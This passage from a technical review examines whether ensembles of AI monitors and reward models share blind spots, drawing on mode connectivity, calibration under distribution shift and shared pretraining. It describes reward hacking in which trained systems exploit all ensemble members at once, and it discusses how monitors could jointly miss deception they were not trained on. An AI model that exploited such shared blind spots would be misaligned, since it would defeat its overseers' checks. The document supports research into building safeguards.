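θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the trained networks and training chooses θ₁₂. The straight line between them crossed a barrier, even after the researchers had reordered the neurons. They conjecture that this holds generally: if no straight low-loss line joins two networks, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, the networks must use different mechanisms. They proved it for a simplified network with one hidden layer and found supporting evidence in larger ones.

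Lubana and colleagues note that a straight low-loss path can still join models that rely on different mechanisms. In a linear model, such a path joins any two exact solutions, whatever features each relies on. In the researchers' simplified setting, it can also join networks with different mechanisms if those mechanisms are similarly complex. So two checks in one basin might still rely on different cues.

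Fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate usually left a network in its original basin, where it kept its old mechanism. In one test, 60% of the original training images had the box, and the researchers then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 images without it. With a medium learning rate, the network classified 75.7% of images without the box correctly, but only 23.6% of images with the box in a random position. When the researchers kept the box and changed the picture, the network's answer matched the box 83.4% of the time. Accuracy with a randomly placed box rose to 73.4% when they added loss terms that pushed the network over a barrier and made it treat images with and without the box alike. If a pretrained model has a shortcut like this, several monitors fine-tuned from it could all keep it, even when the fine-tuning data are clean.

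### What each kind of connection predicts

A curved low-loss path between two models predicts almost nothing about whether they fail in the same way, because such paths connect the two BERT clusters as well as networks that rely on different cues.

A straight connection predicts more, mostly because of how it usually arises. Networks that share a long stretch of training end up in the same basin, and Hepburn and colleagues found, by counting wrong answers, that they also tend to share mistakes. When the connection comes from reordering neurons or from extreme width, the networks may be as different as any separately trained pair. So a developer who already knows how two checks were made learns little more from finding a straight connection between them.

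The barrier is more useful when the training histories are alike, as with the 100 BERT models. Even there, cluster membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in HANS scores, calculated from the two clusters' sizes, averages and spreads. Scores within the large cluster had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and the model that scored 55% belongs to the same cluster as many that did far worse. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) therefore overstates the match when it describes grouping the models by connectivity as essentially equivalent to grouping them by their HANS scores. A model's exact position relative to the two clusters predicts its score somewhat better than membership does.

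A barrier between two models is also weak evidence that they will fail on different cases. The runs that all failed on passive sentences and on the same 526 MNLI pairs came from both clusters. Two checks chosen from opposite sides of the barrier would have followed partly different rules, but both would have missed all of those cases.

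## Is the ensemble's confidence reliable when the inputs change?

Developers seldom have labels for the inputs a monitor receives in use, so they can't count its mistakes as they happen. They can, however, measure the ensemble's confidence without labels. If confidence drops on unfamiliar inputs, developers can send those cases to a person, which reduces the damage from a weakness that all the members share. This safeguard works only if confidence drops on the inputs the ensemble gets wrong.

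### Disagreement as a warning

Training examples tie down the members' answers on similar inputs but leave them freer elsewhere. On an unfamiliar input the members should therefore drift apart, which makes their average less certain. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, split the uncertainty of the average into two parts. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction as U = 1 − Σ p_c², where p_c is the probability of class c. U is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. Then

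U(average prediction) = disagreement + average U of the members

where disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. The table shows three cases for two monitors.

| Probability that an output is safe | Disagreement | Members' own uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% and 99% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

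The average is 50% in the first two cases, so a developer who reviews uncertain outputs would look at both. If the output in the third case is harmful, neither part of the sum gives any warning.

When every member of an ensemble is confident, an unfamiliar input is about as unlikely to make them disagree as a familiar one. Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles of separately trained networks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, using corrupted images and images from newer or different collections. Members disagreed more on these shifted images than on familiar ones because the shifted sets contained more images that each network was already unsure about. Among images on which the members were equally unsure, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and shifted ones. This is evidence against a common defense of ensembles, that disagreement provides a warning no single network can. If it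 did, members would disagree more on unfamiliar images even when their own uncertainty was the same.

The ensembles above were made of separately trained networks. Networks from one region give an even weaker signal that the inputs have changed. When Fort and colleagues tested networks on house-number images, the predictions of sets from a single training run diverged at most 40% as much as those of separately trained networks.

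Networks that are equally accurate on familiar data can differ in how well they recognise unfamiliar data. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five networks on ImageNet from different seeds, with accuracies between 74.2% and 74.5%. For each network, they set a detection threshold that 95% of familiar images passed, then counted how many nature photographs from another collection also passed. With a detector that uses the network's internal features, between 47% and 85% of these photographs passed, depending on the seed. With a simpler detector that uses only the network's highest predicted probability, the range was 56% to 61%.

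Averaging four of the networks lowered the share of unfamiliar photographs that got through from 63% to 41% for the first detector. For the second, simpler detector, where the networks all failed at a similar rate, it lowered the share only from 58% to 53%. Separate training therefore helps most when the networks differ in what they detect. Fang and colleagues also averaged networks sampled at random around a single trained one, and this helped less than averaging separately trained networks.

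### Two scores for confidence

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy. Sort the N predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions n_m in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

If a bin holds 200 answers with an average confidence of 90%, and 160 of them are right, its gap is 0.10. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) also uses a signed version that leaves out the absolute value. It equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative score means overconfidence.

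Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so lower is better. In a two-way choice, a mistake made with 99% confidence adds 4.6 to the sum before averaging, while one made with 60% confidence adds 0.9.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a check useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can be perfectly calibrated by predicting the overall class frequencies for every input. If 1% of outputs are bad, a monitor that labels every output safe with 99% confidence has an ECE of zero and misses every bad output.

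Both scores can also hide a blind spot. Suppose an ensemble of three monitors judges 1,000 outputs, and all three give the same verdict with 90% confidence every time. They are right on 900 outputs, so the ECE is zero and the NLL is 0.325. Now suppose 50 of the outputs contain a kind of deception that was absent from training, and all three monitors are wrong on every one. On those 50 outputs the ECE is 0.9 and the NLL is 2.3, but the overall scores are the same as they would be if the 100 mistakes were scattered at random.

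### Corrupted images

Ovadia and colleagues trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test set, one for each of 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Their deep ensembles had ten members. For temperature scaling, they chose the temperature using clean images. For the dropout method, they left dropout on at test time, so the members are variants of a single trained model. The table gives the median ECE over the corrupted test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

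| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, dropout was as well calibrated as the deep ensemble at the median, but it did much worse on the harder corruptions. A developer who tested only mild shifts could conclude that variants of one network were as good as ten separate ones. Calibration got worse for every method as the corruption increased, and good calibration on clean images usually didn't carry over to corrupted ones. Most of the benefit of ensembling came from the first five members.

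The ensemble did not have an advantage on every task. For predicting clicks on advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing some of the input features at random. The ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, no better than the single network's 0.097, although its Brier score was better. On a genetics task, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria were tested on a mixture of those classes and 60 new ones. Deep ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were right.

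Researchers disagree on whether these gains come from having several separate networks or just from having more parameters. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their single networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium and strong corruption. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had nearly the same Brier score, and found that the two approaches tended to improve predictions on the same images. Across many architectures, they also found that an ensemble performed about as well on shifted data, including in calibration, as a single network that matched it on familiar data.

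The two findings may be compatible. Abe and colleagues' claim is about single networks that match the ensemble on familiar images, and doubling the filters may not produce such a network. They accept that an ensemble beats its own members. But if one larger network can improve as much when the inputs change, the ensemble's improvement is poor evidence that its members fail independently.

### Better calibration from one region

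Some results favour ensembles from a single region. Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG, which draws its members at random from around one training run, with deep ensembles of the same 164-layer network on CIFAR-100.

| Ensemble | NLL |
|---|---|
| Three separately trained networks | 0.6922 |
| SWAG, one run | 0.6595 |
| Five separately trained networks | 0.6478 |
| Three separate SWAG runs combined | 0.6178 |

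SWAG did better than three separate networks and nearly as well as five, with about a fifth of the training that five require. By linear interpolation, its score matched that of about four and a half separate networks, within the range that Ashukha and colleagues later found for SWAG on CIFAR-100. Maddox and colleagues attribute the advantage over three networks to calibration, since the three were highly accurate together, at 82.1%. Combining three SWAG runs gave the best score, so separate training still added something that more draws around one run probably would not have.

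Those figures are for familiar test images, but SWAG can also do well when the images change. Maddox and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL-10, which has similar classes but different photographs. SWAG improved calibration there, while temperature scaling didn't work well. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Seligmann and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.018 for SWAG, 0.075 for a deep ensemble and 0.217 for a single network.

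The signed scores show that SWAG's advantage came from being less confident in general, which happened to match its accuracy at the strongest corruption. On the most corrupted images, the deep ensemble was right 73.3% of the time with an average confidence of 80.8%, while SWAG was right 69.6% of the time with an average confidence of 70.8%. On moderately corrupted images, SWAG was underconfident, with 80.6% accuracy and 77.5% confidence, and its ECE was slightly worse than the deep ensemble's. Between the two levels of corruption, SWAG's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, but its confidence fell by less than 7.

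Combining several SWAG runs made the predictions more accurate but underconfident at both levels. At the strongest corruption, average confidence was 8 points below accuracy. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that averaging usually makes predictions less confident, which improves calibration only if the original predictions were overconfident.

### Ensembles from low-loss simplexes

Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, report beating deep ensembles in accuracy, calibration and robustness to shift with networks drawn from low-loss simplexes. A simplex is the simplest solid shape in a given number of dimensions: a line segment, a triangle, a tetrahedron and so on. The construction starts from one trained network w and adds a second corner θ₁, which trains until networks anywhere on the segment between them have low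 loss. A third corner θ₂ then turns the segment into a low-loss triangle. The network at a random point of the triangle is

aw + bθ₁ + cθ₂, with a, b and c random, none negative, and a + b + c = 1

Each training step draws five networks from the shape and moves only the newest corner, so as to reduce

(average loss of the five networks) − λ log(volume of the shape)

The second term pushes the corners apart, because without it the shape could shrink to a point. Training a new corner on CIFAR-10 takes 10 epochs, compared with 200 for a new network.

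The ensembles that beat deep ensembles, however, used more than one simplex. Benton and colleagues trained several networks from separate random starts and built a simplex around each. With three VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, adding members from a triangle around each network cut the deep ensemble's error from about 6.2% to about 5.7%. This supports adding nearby networks to a deep ensemble, which Fort and colleagues also found useful, but not replacing the deep ensemble with them.

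In a closer test of a connected region, reported in the same paper, Benton and colleagues joined separately trained networks through shared corners so that all of them belonged to one low-loss structure. In one case, they joined seven networks through nine corners. Averaging networks drawn from such structures improved somewhat on the baselines, but Benton and colleagues write that these shapes "do not lead to highly performant ensembles".

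Simplexes also helped little with an image transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The low-loss simplex was tiny, and the networks in it varied less. The simplex ensemble was slightly more accurate than a deep ensemble but had a slightly worse negative log-likelihood.

### Fine-tuned models and real-world shifts

Seligmann and colleagues used datasets with real-world shifts rather than artificial ones such as blur and noise. They tested models on photographs from new camera traps, satellite images from later years, and reviews by people who wrote none of the training reviews. They also fine-tuned a model to recognise toxic online comments and scored it separately on comments that mention different demographic groups. The text tasks used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each ensemble had four or five members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

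| Task | Single model: accuracy | Single model: ECE | Ensemble: accuracy | Ensemble: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new camera sites | 70.8% | 0.140 | 75.2% | 0.019 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 31.0% | 0.526 | 34.2% | 0.271 |
| Reviews by new reviewers | 65.5% | 0.067 | 65.9% | 0.058 |
| Toxic comments, all | 91.6% | 0.012 | 91.6% | 0.010 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 42.0% | 0.353 | 41.9% | 0.349 |

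The toxic-comment ensemble was well calibrated on average, but its four models were overconfident on the same group of comments, so averaging them made almost no difference. Over all comments, the ensemble's confidence was within about a percentage point of its accuracy. On the worst group, its average confidence was 77%, but it was right 42% of the time, which is below chance for a yes-or-no question.

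Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the DistilBERT ensemble's members start so close together that they all settle in the same minimum of the loss. The fine-tuned image models also started from a common checkpoint but gained a good deal from ensembling, so shared pretraining can't be the whole explanation. Despite that gain, the satellite ensemble was 61% confident in its worst region, where it was right 34% of the time. DistilBERT is the only language model in the study, and Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the failure of ensembles could be specific to that model.

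SWAG had a lower ECE than the ensemble on the worst group of comments, at 0.197, but this doesn't show that it was better at distinguishing hard comments from ordinary ones. Its average confidence was low everywhere, at 63% on the worst group and about 73% over all comments, where it was right 88% of the time. The ordinary ensemble's confidence fell further, from 93% overall to 77% on the worst group. Sending every verdict below 70% confidence to a human reviewer would probably catch more of SWAG's mistakes on the worst group, but it would also send the reviewer many ordinary comments.

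### Sampled adapters for large language models

Storing and running several copies of a large language model is expensive, so recent work varies only a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which are the only parts that train. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, turn one such adapter into an ensemble by switching parts of it on and off:

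W = W₀ + z₁b₁a₁ + z₂b₂a₂ + … + z_r b_r a_r

Here b_j is a column of B, a_j is a row of A, and each z_j is randomly 1 or 0. Training sets A, B, and the probability that each z_j is 1. At test time the model draws ten sets of z's and averages the ten predictions. The ensemble members share the same frozen weights and trained components, and differ only in which components are active.

Methods of this type can greatly improve calibration. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters and report reductions of up to 84% in ECE and 76% in NLL, though typical reductions were smaller. Accuracy stayed competitive on both familiar and shifted data, and training took about 1.2 times as much compute as ordinary LoRA.

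Such gains don't necessarily come from having several members. *C-LoRA* (2025) describes an adapter whose uncertainty depends on the input, tested with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 on six common-sense reasoning tasks. The adapter was slightly less accurate but much better calibrated. A version that draws no samples was better calibrated on five of the six tasks than a rival method that averaged ten sampled adapters and then applied temperature scaling. That version makes only one prediction per question, so independence between members can't explain its result.

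Those *C-LoRA* results come from questions like the ones used for fine-tuning, so they may not hold when the inputs change. Ovadia and colleagues found, with much smaller models, that better calibration on familiar inputs usually didn't carry over to shifted ones. Zhang and colleagues also note that ordinary fine-tuning can fit a language model so closely to the new task that it is overconfident even when it is wrong.

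### When a confident mistake is a joint failure

Improving calibration can leave every verdict unchanged. If a developer applies temperature scaling to each member of an ensemble, the members still miss the same outputs together. They are just less confident about those outputs, which helps only if someone reviews low-confidence cases.

High confidence, on the other hand, does reveal something about joint failures. Suppose J monitors each give a probability that an output is safe, and the ensemble averages them. A monitor that leans towards "unsafe" contributes at most 0.5. If even one does so, the average can be no higher than

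1 − 1/(2J)

which is 83% for three monitors and 90% for five. So when five monitors pass a bad output with an average confidence above 90%, all five have missed it. Overconfidence on bad outputs is therefore a direct sign of shared error in a small ensemble. The reverse doesn't hold, because all five could miss an output with 55% confidence each.

Calibration can predict the number of joint failures as long as the mix of inputs stays the same. If five well-calibrated monitors pass 1,000 outputs with an average confidence of 98% on each, about 20 of those outputs are bad, and all five monitors missed them. But if a kind of deception that none of the monitors recognises becomes ten times as common, the number of joint misses can rise several-fold while the average confidence stays at 98%.

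## What do reward models and monitors share when they are fine-tuned from one pretrained model?

When developers train a system for high reward scores, the training steadily selects outputs that fool the reward models, which changes the mix of inputs those models score. The earlier tests did not involve this kind of selection, because nobody chose the corrupted photographs to fool the classifiers.

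Language-model checks also tend to be closely related, because most developers fine-tune them from one of a few existing pretrained models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied 10 leading open-weight reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They concentrated on the Llama family from Meta and the Gemma family from Google because so many of the models on the public RewardBench ranking came from these two.

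### An early negative result

A reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Training usually assumes that people prefer answer y₂ to answer y₁ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

and adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as likely as possible. A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of being preferred.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles of reward models on human comparisons of summaries. All members started from the same pretrained model, with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Each had its own randomly initialized final layer and trained on its own random half of the data. They hoped that disagreement between members would show which comparisons were most worth having people label. With a limit of 4,096 comparisons, choosing the ones on which members disagreed most was no better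 than choosing at random.

Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a reward model whose probabilities they knew exactly, so they could measure the ensemble's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error. The average prediction was still well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because all of them came from one pretrained model, but they had no separately pretrained models to compare with and tested only one task. *RewardUQ* (2026), a newer comparison of methods, found that a reward model's size and initialisation had the largest effect on accuracy and calibration.

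### Twenty-five reward models from five pretraining runs

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with reward models fine-tuned from different ones. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were to judge summaries of Reddit posts, a digital assistant's replies, and whether a summary agrees with its source.

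The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. At the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on assistant replies and 91.3% on factual agreement. The standard deviation between models was at most 1.2 percentage points for any task or size.

The differences appeared when a reward model was used to select an answer. Eisenstein and colleagues took the answer that one model scored highest among K candidates, then scored it with the other models. The table gives the average scores with K set to 64 for summaries and 32 for replies. The gap between the first and third scores is how much the selecting model overrates the answer compared with models from other pretraining runs. The last column, calculated from these scores, is the share of that gap that also appears in models from the same pretraining run.

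| Task and size | Chooser's own score | Same pretraining | Different pretraining | Share of overrating repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 73% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 71% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 53% |
| Replies, 220 million | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 64% |
| Replies, 770 million | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 | 52% |
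| Replies, 3 billion | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 41% |

A second reward model from the same pretraining run would therefore repeat about half or more of the first one's overrating. That fraction falls as the models grow, which is mildly encouraging, but results from three sizes up to 3 billion parameters are weak evidence about much larger models. The true overrating is probably worse than the table shows, because even the separately pretrained models learned from the same human preferences.

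When two of the largest models each chose from 16 summaries, they also picked the same one more often if they shared their pretraining (57% of the time) than if they didn't (40%).

### Finetune and pretrain ensembles compared

Eisenstein and colleagues built finetune and pretrain ensembles from these models, with five members in each. Adding the same amount to every answer's score for one prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so two members' scores could have different zero points, which would make the lowest or median score meaningless. A small penalty during training prevents this by pulling the scores for each pair of answers towards a sum of zero.

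The next table shows how often the answer the ensemble scored highest beat an ordinary answer from the same system, according to a larger T5 reward model. The ensembles averaged their members' scores, which usually worked as well, or nearly as well, as any other way of combining them.

| Task and size | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
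| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Finetune ensembles beat single models in every row, but they achieved only between 38% and 70% of the pretrain ensembles' improvement.

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on reward models than choosing among finished answers does, because it changes what the system writes. The usual method maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence between the trained system and the original one, so a smaller λ lets the system move further from the original. Eisenstein and colleagues lowered λ from 0.05 to 0.025 when training on assistant replies with the smallest reward models. The larger model's score for the resulting systems fell from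 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with a finetune ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with a pretrain ensemble. In each case, the system had learned to exploit its reward model (reward hacking, or overoptimisation), but the score fell much less with the pretrain ensemble.

With the largest reward models, the two kinds of ensemble differed little. On the summarization task at the lowest penalty, the score was 1.73 with the single model, 2.36 with the finetune ensemble and 2.37 with the pretrain ensemble. However, the larger T5 model that produced these scores was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those data, to compare the outputs. Its comparisons showed more reward hacking than the T5 scores had. They also showed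 pretrain ensembles doing at least as well as finetune ensembles while the system stayed closer to its starting point.

### Failures that every member shared

Separate pretraining did not prevent all reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that systems developed during training even with a pretrain ensemble, because all its members rewarded them:

- The assistant turned about half of its replies into lists. In the human preference data, about 8% of replies had that format, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
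- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual agreement became very short.
- The same summaries left out numbers, which makes them harder to get wrong but less informative.

This comes partly from the preference data. People had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and the reward models extended those slight preferences far beyond anything in the data. Pretraining five models separately can't remove a tendency that all five then learn from the same labels. On factual agreement, where short answers were an easy way to get a high score, the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally and only slightly better than single models.

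Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Training can push a system's outputs far from that data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Every member may then give a high score to a list of empty advice, with no disagreement among them.

### A more favourable experiment

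*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) had reached a more hopeful conclusion a few months earlier, using only finetune ensembles. Each ensemble had five reward models, fine-tuned from one pretrained Pythia model on the same data with different seeds. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment, first labelling the training comparisons and later scoring the quality of the system's answers.

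Three rules combined the members' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance between members. When the system chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, all three improved the gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. With a quarter of the training labels flipped at random, the improvement was up to about 75%. The lowest-score and variance-penalty rules showed no overoptimisation. Averaging did when labels were flipped, meaning that the gold score eventually fell as the number of answers grew.

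In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also greatly reduced performance. Most of the benefit came from the first four ensemble members.

The two studies differ in ways that probably explain their different conclusions. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the gold model defined quality, so if it favored long answers, the ensemble could not be wrong to reward them. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and found a bias toward long answers. Random label flips are also easy for an ensemble to handle. They don't teach a consistent wrong preference, and members with different seeds fit them differently, which is probably why the members disagreed much more when the labels were noisy. Taking the lowest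 score works as long as at least one member scores a bad answer low, so it gives no protection when people's labels lead every member to score long summaries highly.

### Why selection seeks out shared error

Suppose a system writes K answers to a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest average score from the ensemble. That score is the answer's true quality plus the members' average error, so the winner is likely to be good, overrated or both. Afrin and Shihab prove that

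expected overrating of the winner ≤ b + √(2v log K)

The offset b is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it can't affect which answer is chosen. If the errors are normally distributed, v is the variance of the average error. More generally, the theorem requires extreme errors to be no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with variance v.

The proof is short. Let z_k be the average error on answer k, and let t be any positive number. Then exp(t × largest z_k) is no more than the sum of all the exp(t z_k), and the expected value of that sum is at most K exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

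expected largest error ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The winner's error can't exceed the largest error, so the theorem follows. By a similar argument, the winner's true quality is on average at most 2√(2v log K) below the best available answer's.

Shared error limits how much adding members helps. In the earlier example with five reward models, the shared error had a variance of 0.4 and each member's own error had a variance of 0.6, so v was 0.52. For 64 answers, the bound is 2.08 (with b = 0), and adding unlimited members of this kind would lower it only to 1.82. Five members with fully independent errors of the same total variance would have a bound of 1.29, which would rise to 1.82 only if the user chose among 4,096 answers.

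Selection also changes what kind of error remains. The shared part makes up 40% of the variance of each member's error but 77% of the variance of their average error, because averaging shrinks only the individual parts. If the errors are normally distributed, an average of 77% of the winner's overrating also comes from shared error, which doesn't make the members disagree.

The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so going from 64 answers to 4,096 raises it by only 41%. But the theorem assumes that errors keep the same spread, and reinforcement learning can lead the system to answers with larger errors. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that respond to earlier scores, provided the errors stay within the same limits whatever the search has already found. They warn that this condition can fail when a system trains against the scores.

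### Audits of real reward models in 2026

Afrin and Shihab also measured these quantities in real reward models. Two small language models, SmolLM2 and a Qwen model, each generated up to 32 answers to each of 200 test prompts. The reward models used to choose among these answers included three from the DeBERTa family, one based on Gemma and one based on Mistral. Afrin and Shihab used a separate Llama-based reward model to measure true quality.

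| Answers from | Reward models choosing | Effective number | Winner's overrating | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | One DeBERTa | 1.0 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | Two DeBERTa (two pairs) | 1.10–1.16 | 1.00–1.03 | 1.64–1.72 |
| SmolLM2 | Two DeBERTa, Gemma, Mistral | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen | One DeBERTa | 1.0 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen | Two DeBERTa (two pairs) | 1.09–1.13 | 0.87–1.06 | 1.44–1.63 |
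| Qwen | Two DeBERTa, Gemma, Mistral | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Two models from one family were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and four from three families to about 1.5. The panels of four reduced overrating by a third or more, but the quality lost by choosing the wrong answer fell by only 10% and 16%.

The effective numbers may be too low, because errors in the Llama-based standard count as shared error. Such standards can be poor. Two candidate standards had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

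The school mathematics test mentioned earlier avoids that difficulty because the correct answers are known. Together, its five reward models chose a correct solution on 2.8 percentage points more problems than single reward models on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so there were few correct solutions to choose. Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for this task, but with 80 pairs of solutions, the guarantee was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

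### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models can inherit overrating from pretraining, and Christian and colleagues found that they can also inherit values. Their method uses a reward model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible one-word answer. In earlier work, they tested two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

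The new study used 54 such prompts and two lists of words from psychology. One list concerns agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and the other concerns communion, meaning relationships ("family", "friends"). Across the 10 reward models, the Llama-based ones ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. On average, a Gemma-based model's top 10 answers included 5 communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The pretrained models' probabilities for these words differed in the same way before preference fine-tuning.

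To test whether more preference data would close the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the gap was smaller with more data, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two base models close together. Coste and colleagues had trained their reward models on 46,000 prompts, and Eisenstein and colleagues had used about 22,000 comparisons for assistant replies.

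Training on 100,000 comparisons did not always remove the differences between reward models. Those based on Qwen still differed from the other two, and a published pair, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed greatly after more than 630,000. The pair's training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values.

These results show that models fine-tuned on identical data still have tendencies that depend on their base model. If five reward models all come from Llama, they probably share its leaning, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it. The results don't show that two checks from one base model miss the same harmful output, because preferring "freedom" to "love" isn't a mistake and one-word answers are very different from the long outputs that monitors read.

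### When the monitor and the system share an ancestor

A developer may also fine-tune a monitor from the same pretrained model as the system it watches. If the system states a falsehood that it learned in pretraining, the monitor may accept it too, because both models learned from the same text. The system's error is then like a miss by the first of two checks. In the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.4, the second check missed 43% of what the first had missed. The monitor could miss a similar share of the falsehoods that the system learned in pretraining, even if it catches 95% of bad outputs in general. The monitor may not share faults that the system acquired in later training, because it may not have had that training.

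Research on language-model judges points to a second problem, self-preference, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. On one set of difficult prompts, *UDA* (2025) found that judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges' ratings of those answers.

For a monitor fine-tuned separately from the system, it matters whether a judge's preference for its own outputs extends to related models, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text, and found a family preference in 9 of the 12 pairings among Qwen-based models. This is weak evidence, because if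 each pairing had a 50% chance of showing a preference, nine or more would show one about 7% of the time.

A judge may also favour its family because the family's answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier studies that adjusted for quality and still found family preference, and one in which judges favoured models that behave like them. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such preference in a careful test. Three language models answered the same questions, and the researchers subtracted from each judge's scores both the human ratings and the part shared with judges from other families. The remaining preference was between −0.035 and 0.028 standard deviations for the three families, well within chance.

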